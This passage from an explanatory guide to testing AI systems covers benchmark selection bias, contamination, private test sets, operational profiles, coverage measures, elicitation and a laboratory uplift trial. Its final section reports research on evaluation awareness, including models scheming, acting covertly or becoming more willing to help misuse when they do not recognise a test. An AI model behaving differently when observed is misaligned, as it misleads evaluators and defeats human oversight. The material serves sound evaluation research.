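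The size of the benefit is harder to settle. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This seems fair, since only the luck is a bias. LMArena's own simulation puts the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points. The two identical copies had intervals of roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would have scored about 20 points too high.

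Both sides' arguments support the same remedy, which is to retest the chosen variant on cases that weren't used to choose it. Chatbot Arena can do this easily because visitors keep voting, but a fixed set of 300 messages provides no new cases. When a score is based on votes from before the model's release, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* marks it as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

### Detecting contamination

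A developer can search the training data for passages that match the test cases, though outsiders rarely have the data to do this. The search finds exact copies but can miss paraphrases and translations. It also can't reveal answers that a system looked up during the test. To find those, testers have to read the record of what the system did.

Outsiders can compare scores on the original test with scores on fresh cases. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives recent results for 89 programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. A second benchmark, MaxxBench, slightly changes the requirements or starting code of the same tasks:

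| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The drops in score suggest that the original scores overstate how well these models would handle similar new work. They don't measure contamination precisely, because the changes may also have made the tasks harder, as the new images did for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A model whose training ended before the original tasks appeared would be a useful control. The comparison can also understate contamination, since a remembered solution may still help with a slightly changed task.

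*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes comparing benchmarks to check whether scores on one of them became inflated after its release, which requires no new test cases. But *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* notes that scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to memorization, such as better prompting, stronger tools and updated graders.

A memorisation probe is a check for signs that a model has memorised the test itself. In one probe, TS-Guessing, the tester hides an answer option from a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it exactly. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the hidden option substantially less often on newly generated problems than on three existing benchmarks. The paper introduces the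 method that generated the new problems, so its authors had an interest in that result. They also suspect that patterns in some of the new questions helped the models guess, so a correct guess doesn't prove memorisation. A wrong guess doesn't rule it out either, because a model can do better on a question it has seen without being able to recite it.

The hospital could run a simple check itself by giving the assistant's underlying model the first half of each template and asking for the rest. If the model completed several word for word, the hospital would have good reason to ask the developers whether the templates were in the training data.

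### Private and fresh test sets

It is hard to detect reliably whether test data were used in training or tuning, so it is safer to test on cases the developers can't have seen. *Statement 26*, part of an Australian government standard for AI systems, requires agencies to use different data for formal testing and for development. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and using each one for tuning after its round of testing, since once developers have learned from a set, it can never fully serve as a test again.

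One way to keep test data apart from training and tuning is to use new cases. According to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), LiveBench adds problems every month from recent competitions and other sources. Someone has to write or collect these problems and check their answers each time, and scores from different months may not be comparable because the difficulty can change.

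Private test cases stay useful for longer, but testers still expose them by using them. In October 2026 Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI (since renamed CAISSI). Scale's head of policy told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that the questions had to be new to every model. Yet if a tester sends private questions to a model on its developer's servers, the developer could in principle record them. Testers have relied on contracts and developers' promises not to keep logs.

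A pilot in August 2026 tried to remove the need for those promises. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of one of Google's Gemini Flash Lite models inside a protected computing environment. The evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and Google could not see the prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute supplied unpublished prompts. The environment ran on Google's cloud, so the guarantee depends on the environment's cryptographic checks.

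Thresholdout, a procedure from Dwork and colleagues, also lets analysts reuse one private held-out set safely. Analysts can use the training data freely but can query the held-out set only through a program. If a result on the training data is close to the held-out result, the program confirms only that they are close. If they differ, it returns a figure with random noise added. This feedback is less exact, but it reveals so little about individual cases that analysts can make many more queries before results on the held-out set become unreliable.

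The hospital can easily get unseen cases from its own inbox. It could use messages that arrived after the developers finalized the assistant's configuration, have clinicians label them, and share the score, but not the messages, with the developers.

### How NIST keeps its test data blind

In July 2026 NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), in which it tests volunteers' models on data that neither the public nor the models' developers can see. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) sets out the general process, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) gives the details for one of the first three tests. In outline:

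1. A data provider gives NIST an original dataset that others can't access, with a task to perform on it. The genome test uses 10,000 images of DNA sequencing data, created in April 2026.
2. NIST publishes a specification with the form of the input, the required output and the scoring rule. It keeps the test images and answers private.
3. A developer accepts the programme's rules and submits a model that works with NIST's software interface. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page says that it protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.
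4. NIST tests the model in a sequestered environment, meaning one closed to outsiders. For each image, the model receives a list of supposed genetic variants and has to decide whether all of them are correct.
5. NIST compares the decisions with the reference answers. The score is the average of two error rates, one for accepting incorrect lists and one for rejecting correct ones. NIST estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results.
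6. NIST publishes the model's name, its score and the uncertainty.

NIST's *AITE Overview* says that NIST posts results for all submitted systems, so a developer can't submit 27 variants and report only the best. Each score still reveals a little about the private data, so a developer who submitted often enough could begin to overfit to it.

The programme is too new to show much yet. NIST's *AITE Test Results* began with results from one example model, which had an average error rate of 0.56 on the genome test. Giving the same answer every time would result in an error rate of 0.50. NIST warns users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

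### Checking cases that nobody else can see

Keeping test data secret makes errors in it harder to find. OpenAI could identify broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because it could read them, but outsiders can't inspect NIST's images or their labels. They have to rely on NIST's account of its own checks, which vary in thoroughness. Four experts independently inspected all 641 labelled images in the quantum-physics test, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Quantum Dot Control* (2026). For the genome test, an expert only spot-checked the data, although earlier work had validated the method.

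The owner of a private test can let others check it for faults by releasing a random sample of cases. The sample has to be random so that the owner can't pick the cleanest cases, and the owner has to retire the released cases from future tests. If a sample of 100 has no faults, readers can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of a large set is faulty. The owner could instead let a third party inspect the cases privately, which exposes fewer of them but requires everyone else to trust the inspector. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to share enough for others to understand and trust their results, and either approach could help with that.

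The hospital would face the same objection if its private test found misses and the developers disputed the labels. It couldn't simply give the developers its patients' messages, and doing so would also spoil the test. A clinician from another hospital could read the disputed messages under a confidentiality agreement and report how many of the labels were wrong.

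## Check that the test cases represent the conditions of use

The developers could test the wrong mix of messages even if they labeled their 300 messages correctly, graded them accurately and kept them out of the training data. *Representativeness* is the degree to which test cases and test conditions match those in actual use. At the hospital, 30% of urgent messages are either dictated or written with translation software. Only 15 of the developers' 300 messages (5%) were of this kind, and the rest were typed English.

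Dictated and translated messages may well be harder to sort. Dictation software can garble drug names, and a literal translation of an idiom for breathlessness may make the symptom sound mild.

### The operational profile

An *operational profile* describes which inputs a system receives in use and how often each kind occurs. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) takes the idea from Musa's 1993 work in conventional software engineering. It argues that reliability depends on how people use a system and that an assessment should therefore include the profile explicitly.

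The same assistant can have very different miss rates under different profiles. Suppose it misses 0.5% of typed urgent messages and 5% of dictated or translated ones. It would miss about 0.7% of urgent messages with the developers' mix and 1.85% with the hospital's. If the share of dictated and translated messages rose to 40%, it would miss 2.3%.

To build its profile, the hospital could take a random sample of all the messages in its inbox, have clinicians mark the urgent ones and count how many of those belong to each group. It shouldn't use only the messages that the assistant flagged. If the assistant often misses dictated messages, they will be under-represented in that sample, and the profile will make the group that the assistant handles worst look rarer than it is.

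Profiles also go out of date. Adding a dictation button to the patient portal, for example, could change the hospital's mix of inputs within a week. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, treats it as certain that AI models in use will encounter conditions that were not in their training data.

### Sampling from use and searching for faults

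Testers can sample cases from the operational profile or design cases to make the system fail. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) calls these operational testing and debug testing.

Only operational testing directly estimates the failure rate. If the hospital draws urgent messages at random from its inbox, each has a chance of being a miss equal to the miss rate in use, so the share of misses in the sample estimates that rate. A larger sample makes the estimate less uncertain.

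In debug testing, the share of failures also depends on the tester. If a clinician writes 100 difficult messages and the assistant misses 20, the assistant may be poor or the clinician may be good at finding its weaknesses. A result with no misses is just as hard to turn into a failure rate, because the clinician may have looked in the wrong places.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that testers who search for faults without considering the operational profile are likely to waste effort on failures that are unrealistic or very rare in use. They propose searching for failures that users are relatively likely to meet.

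Random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults. If one urgent message in 1,000 describes a particular drug reaction, a random sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including at least one. A clinician who suspects a problem can write ten such messages in a few minutes.

The hospital therefore needs both kinds of testing, with separate records. *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) similarly separates looking for weak points while developers are still improving the model from later measuring its performance on a test set that represents the intended use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes profile-based testing as established practice for conventional software, backed by industry standards, but still at an early stage for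 machine learning. It identifies only two earlier works on machine learning that explicitly considered the profile in testing.

### Estimating the failure rate group by group

A test with the wrong mix can still be useful if the testers know which group each case belongs to. They calculate a failure rate for each group and weight it by the group's share in use:

estimated failure rate = Σ (share of group *g* in use × failure rate in group *g*).

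This is a *stratified estimate*, and the groups are called strata. It is valid if the shares are right and the test cases within each group resemble those in use. Weighting can correct for having too few dictated messages, but not for unrealistic ones, such as if the developers made the 15 dictated test messages by reading typed messages aloud in a quiet office.

The developers recorded no misses in either group, so the estimate is zero whatever the weights. The weights do change the confidence bound. For *n* independent cases with no failures, the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For the 15 dictated or translated messages, that gives

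1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%.

The hospital receives about 4,380 urgent messages of this kind a year, so the test result is consistent with the system missing almost 800 of them. The number may be even higher, because the calculation treats the 15 test messages as independent when they may come from as few as three templates.

Taken as one group, the 300 messages gave a bound of 0.99%. That figure holds only if the test has the same mix as the inbox. With the hospital's mix, the worst case that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect record is that the assistant never misses a typed message and misses 18.1% of the others. The bound on the overall rate is then

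0.70 × 0% + 0.30 × 18.1% ≈ 5.4%,

which is more than five times as high. If 90 of the 300 messages had been dictated or translated, the overall bound would have stayed at 0.99%, and the bound for that group would have been about 3.3%.

### Over-sampling rare, severe cases

The hospital may want a test mix that deliberately differs from its inbox. Suppose 2% of urgent messages mention suicidal thoughts, or about 292 a year. A random sample of 1,000 urgent messages would contain about 20 of them, too few for a useful estimate. The hospital could instead test 300 of these messages and 700 others, and correct for the unusual mix afterwards. Here are some invented results:

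| Group | Share in use | Tested | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 2% | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| All other urgent messages | 98% | 700 | 7 | 1% |

The assistant missed 37 of the 1,000 messages, but 3.7% isn't its miss rate in use, because the test contained far more messages about suicide than the inbox does. The stratified estimate is

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.18%.

The standard error of a stratified estimate is the square root of

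Σ *w*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*,

where *w* is a group's share in use, *p* its failure rate and *n* the number of cases tested. Here it comes to 0.37 percentage points, against 0.34 for an ordinary random sample of 1,000. The hospital gives up a little precision in the overall rate. In return, the standard error for messages about suicide falls from about 6.7 points to 1.7.

The assistant would miss about 29 messages a year from patients with suicidal thoughts. This is the most important result, and the overall rate of 1.18% doesn't show it. The hospital should set a separate tolerable rate for that group, because a low overall rate doesn't make those misses acceptable.

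### Coverage of requirements and combinations

*Coverage* is the share of the relevant situations, requirements or combinations of conditions that the tests exercise. It helps testers find gaps, but it doesn't measure how often a system fails.

To measure coverage by requirement, testers list what the system must handle and calculate the share of items that have at least one test case. The hospital could match each of the 60 templates to an urgent condition listed in its triage rules. If the rules named 80 conditions and the templates covered 52, coverage would be 65%, and the other 28 conditions would be the obvious ones to write new tests for.

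Testers of AI systems often skip this step. According to Jöckel and colleagues, testers usually collect a sample that is meant to represent the intended use, without defining what it must include. The sample can then miss important conditions, such as snow-covered signs in a test of traffic-sign recognition.

A list of single conditions may miss failures that occur only when conditions coincide. An assistant might handle dictated messages and long messages well but fail on long dictated ones. *Combinatorial testing* looks for such failures without trying every combination. Suppose the hospital varies four conditions:

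- how the patient wrote the message (typed, dictated or translated)
- its length (short, medium or long)
- its subject (chest pain, suicidal thoughts or a drug reaction)
- its sender (patient, parent or carer).

There are 81 possible combinations, but nine well-chosen messages include every pair of values, and 27 include every set of three. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, cite studies suggesting that interactions among six or fewer factors trigger most software failures. They add that the method depends on how well testers choose the factors and values. A condition that nobody lists, such as "written by a frightened teenager", will not appear in any combination.

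The system may handle one message correctly and fail on another worded slightly differently, so the hospital might want 20 messages for each important pair. Even then, it would have to weight the results by the profile before drawing conclusions about the overall miss rate, because the method tests rare combinations as much as common ones.

Researchers have also proposed measures that compare test cases with the training data, such as *surprise adequacy*, which measures how much a test input differs from that data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues criticise such measures for ignoring the environment in which people will use the system. For example, a test set could contain many surprising messages but almost no dictated ones.

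### Coverage of a network's internal activity

Programmers who test conventional software often measure how much of the code their tests run. A neural network has no comparable lines of decision logic, so researchers looked for a substitute inside the network. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons (its small computing units) that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold:

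neuron coverage = neurons activated above the threshold by at least one test / all neurons.

*DeepXplore* presented neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test activates, as a much better measure of how comprehensive the test is than the share of code executed. A standard set of 10,000 test images activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks that read handwritten digits.

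Other experiments suggested that high neuron coverage is too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs could bring coverage close to 100%, and that unusual behaviour could still appear after that. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold used. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which the same activity produces 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

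Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested whether higher coverage helps to find faults. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks that classified images or steered a car, using attacks that make small changes to an image until the network errs. They added a term to these attacks to raise neuron coverage, and counted successful attacks as defects. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and defects, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with negative correlations in 44 of 64 results. This is evidence about one kind of defect in fairly small networks. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, though they do not call it useless.

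Later work mostly supported them. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended another critical study, using four datasets and nine models. Methods guided by coverage uncovered fewer defects than methods guided by the network's gradients, which indicate how to change an input to increase the error. Developers can also retrain a model on the failures that testers find, but Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between models retrained on examples that raised coverage and those retrained on examples that didn't.

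One of their results favours the coverage-guided methods. Retraining a model on failures found with gradients didn't repair the failures found with coverage guidance, or vice versa. The two approaches therefore seem to find different faults, so a tester who used only the more productive one could miss some.

In 2023 another team proposed Neural Coverage, which replaces the threshold with a measure of how widely the neurons' outputs vary, individually and together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that Neural Coverage can fall when testers add tests. If two inputs produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

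The inventors' remedy was to update the value only when it rises, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In this example, the final value is 62.5 if the smaller pair runs first and 100 if the larger pair does. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no upper limit, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

For now, high internal coverage should add little to confidence in a system, and the hospital would learn more by counting its dictated messages.

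### Realistic test conditions

Representative messages aren't enough if the testers handle them under artificial conditions. The US Air Force has traditionally separated developmental testing, which checks a system against its technical specification, from operational testing. According to the National Academies, operational testing has representative personnel use the system in its planned environment, under conditions as close as possible to real operations.

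NIST tried a comparable approach with chatbots in ARIA 0.1, a pilot that combined three kinds of test (NIST, 2025). In model testing, each application received a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose and chatted for as long as they liked. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan a meal and plan a trip.

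Annotators assessed 508 dialogues, and NIST converted the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where higher scores indicate more risk. Field testers and red teamers also answered questionnaires, which the fixed prompts could not supply. To compare like with like, the table averages only the five annotator questions that appear in all three kinds of test:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
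|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

The trip planner looked safer with fixed prompts than it did in the field, and the meal planner looked much riskier. This is likely because there were only five fixed prompts for trips and eight for meals. Field testers chose their own meals, whereas seven of the eight fixed meal prompts asked how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one of those seven specified "the more raw, the better".

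These are example results from a pilot, and NIST lists the treatment of uncertainty as future work, so the smaller gaps may not reflect real differences. NIST also warns against comparing one application with another. The field testers were still following a study's instructions, so their use only approximated real use.

### Typical and best performance

Some claims are about how a system usually performs, and others are about the most it could do. The hospital needs to know how the assistant performs on an ordinary day. A government worried about misuse needs to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon if that person tried hard enough.

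A test can badly understate what a model can do. The model may misread an ambiguous instruction, refuse the task, run at low reasoning effort or lack a tool it needs. For example, someone testing whether a model can find faults in a large program might not give it any way to search the files. If the model fails for that reason, a user who gives it a search tool might still succeed.

*Capability elicitation* means adjusting prompts, settings and tools so that the test measures ability at the level relevant to the claim. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its guide that evaluators may seriously misjudge a model without elicitation. The Network also warns against the opposite error of fitting prompts so closely to the test cases that the score becomes too high. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70–80%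 of the items and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final result.

Weak prompting understates what a model can do, so it gives false reassurance when a developer claims that the model *can't* do something harmful. When the claim is that a product works well, test results are falsely reassuring if they come from a heavily optimised version that customers don't receive.

The number of attempts can have a similar effect. Suppose an assistant misses 10% of urgent messages each time it reads them. If the developers let it read every message three times and counted a flag on any reading as a pass, they would record misses at a rate of

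0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000, assuming that the three readings fail independently. That might be a fair description of what the model can do. It would be a useless description of an assistant that reads each message once.

A prompt may suit one model better than another, which complicates comparisons between them. The International Network recommends always scoring the outputs in the same way. Whether to use the same prompts depends on the aim. A buyer who will write one prompt and never revise it should test every model with that prompt, while someone comparing the models' best performance should tune the prompt for each.

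### A laboratory trial and what the benchmarks suggested

A capable model may still be of limited use to its users. Leading models had outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experimental planning and troubleshooting, which raised concern that they could help beginners learn dangerous laboratory skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether they could with a randomised trial in a real laboratory.

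The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025, with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

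The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. In a separate survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

So few people succeeded that the trial can't show that AI made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have greatly lowered or greatly raised the success rate. Because the internet group's success rate was low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

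Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

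The paper offers two explanations for the gap between the benchmark and laboratory results. First, experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. In the trial, models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks. Second, beginners may not make full use of a model's abilities. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to be enough.

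The scores may have been accurate for the benchmark questions, but it was a mistake to treat them as a forecast of what beginners would achieve at a laboratory bench. The trial is also limited in scope, since it covered only models from mid-2025 and people with four hours of training in AI use. Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst that leading models could enable.

The hospital could run a smaller trial of the same kind, showing staff the assistant's flags on randomly chosen days and comparing how long urgent messages wait with and without them. A correct flag doesn't help a patient if the nurses have stopped looking at flags, and even a perfectly representative set of test messages wouldn't reveal that.

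## Check whether the system behaves differently when it recognises a test

The hospital could test the assistant on perfectly lifelike messages and still get a misleading result. For example, the testers might send all 300 messages in one batch at night, from an account with no other records. If the assistant handles messages more carefully in those circumstances, the test result won't show how it handles messages from patients.

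*Evaluation awareness* is a system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, whether or not it then acts differently. The term doesn't imply consciousness. *The Evaluation Differential* treats the test setting as one more input that may affect behaviour, and defines the size of the effect as

ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour in test-like settings and P_D is the rate in settings like ordinary use. In its hypothetical example, a model schemes (secretly works against its instructions) in 5% of test runs, and the safety claim is that it schemes in at most 10% of cases in use. If ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 + 20 = 25%, so the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it.

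Running more tests of the same kind only measures how the system behaves in tests (P_T) more precisely. Averaging results across test-like and ordinary settings hides any difference between the two. A system that always behaves well in tests and never in use scores 50% on an equal mix, and so does one that behaves well half the time in both settings. Testers have to measure each setting separately.

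### Recognising a test and saying so

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses the difference between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Evidence about one of these can be a poor guide to the others. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) includes a clear example from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested an early version of the model and compared it with two older ones:

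| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated about a fifth as often as the older models, but it was better at recognising tests. Counting only the mentions would have suggested that evaluation awareness was fading. The last row is harder to interpret without the false-alarm rate, since a model that called every conversation a test would score 100%.

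Models' internal activity also shows that they can distinguish tests from ordinary use, even when their output doesn't mention a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with public weights. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study that differed only in whether the wording suggested a test or ordinary use. They recorded how each model's internal activity differed within the pairs, then used that difference to separate new benchmark questions from real conversations.

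The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test item gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. All six models scored above 0.7 at the layer where the signal worked best. Yet an AI grader found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's written responses. The correlation between the internal signal and the written responses stayed below 0.19 for every model, mostly no better than a random signal.

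If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few statements by models that they were being tested, and treats the count as a lower bound on how often they recognised it.

### How well models can tell

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026) measured how well models recognise tests when asked directly. The team collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, covering both chats and longer tasks with software tools. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. A question that works well for one model may work badly for another,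 so the team used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model.

The 12 models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

Li and colleagues regard such results as an upper bound on how often models would recognise a test unprompted, if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The results also depend on which model wrote the real conversations. This explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every model rated the conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A tester who takes real conversations from one model and test conversations from another may partly be measuring a difference in writing style.

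Smaller open models are worse at recognising tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (June 2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues tested 37 of them on 500 chat transcripts, and 24 did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions improved detection by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger added about 0.07.

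Much of this ability came from recognising a format. Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts in which both test questions and ordinary requests appeared in benchmark and casual styles. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and one model that had scored 0.676 on the chat transcripts dropped to 0.508, which is close to guessing. In another experiment, rewording the prompts sharply reduced some models' accuracy at recognising tests, but a classifier reading their internal activity still separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly.

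The study's main result is that only one of the 15 correlations between six measures of evaluation awareness was statistically significant. With 32 to 36 models in each comparison, Nayan and colleagues could have missed weak relationships, but the measures clearly aren't interchangeable. In the one significant correlation (−0.79), models that were better at recognising tests tended to be less affected by how a harmful request was framed, so a high detection score doesn't imply a large change in behaviour.

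### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those with a warning that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% of those with a statement that the situation was real. The average drop may therefore come from any reminder that the answer matters, rather than from observation in particular.

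Averages also hide large differences between models. One model complied 30.1 percentage points more often when the introduction called the situation hypothetical. A separate experiment tested one model on 2,587 pairs of prompts and found that calling a task hypothetical cut outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%. Compliance barely changed, and ambiguous answers replaced most of the missing refusals.

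In those experiments, the prompt told the model what kind of situation it was in. In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, instead changed how models reasoned about their situation. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, covert behaviour increased when the experimenters suppressed this reasoning and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being tested. Because the experimenters made the change themselves, this is evidence that awareness affected the behaviour. The study also found that training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

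Anthropic did a related experiment on Opus 4.6 by weakening each of four internal signals linked to evaluation awareness. Weakening one of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The model became more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful standing instructions. Weakening the others had much smaller effects. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever signal Anthropic weakened. Scores on a biology benchmark didn't change significantly either.

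Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real life than its tests suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would also do this outside tests.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion. According to Kaplan's summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what the models did.

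The findings are compatible if recognition affects some behaviours and not others, as it seemed to in Anthropic's experiment. They may also differ because a statement is a poor sign of recognition. Suppose a model recognises 800 of 1,000 tests but says so in only 100. It misbehaves in 10% of the tests it recognises and 20% of those it doesn't. A researcher who compares the runs with and without a statement would find:

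- with a statement: 10 of 100 runs, or 10%
- without a statement: 70 of the 700 recognised tests and 40 of the 200 unrecognised ones, or 110 of 900 (12.2%).

The gap is only 2.2 points, although recognition lowers the rate by 10 points. This would not explain a null result from an experiment that directly added or removed the statements. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to change whether the same models recognise a test, check the internal signals to confirm the change, and measure several kinds of behaviour. If stated awareness still made no difference on the tasks where OpenAI and Apollo Research found an effect, the two results would really conflict.

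### An evaluator that declined to give an assessment

Evaluation awareness has already prevented an outside evaluator from reaching a conclusion. In January 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo Research access to two early versions of Opus 4.6 to test the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often stated that it was being evaluated.

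Apollo gave no formal assessment because it concluded that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It co-wrote a statement for Anthropic's system card saying that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

AISI made a different choice about the same model. It reported finding no research sabotage, and added that evaluation awareness made the validity of its results harder to judge. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who sees only "no sabotage found" will be more reassured than AISI's caveat justifies.

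AISI recorded stated awareness of being tested in 2.3% of interactions, while Apollo described high levels. The two evaluators used different tests, and perhaps different early versions of the model. A model's rate of stated awareness is therefore not fixed, and testers should measure it again for each test.

### What testers can do

*Use cases from real life.* Real conversations contain fewer signs of a test. *The Evaluation Differential* cites Anthropic's work, in which internal signals of test recognition appeared on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. They appeared in fewer than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

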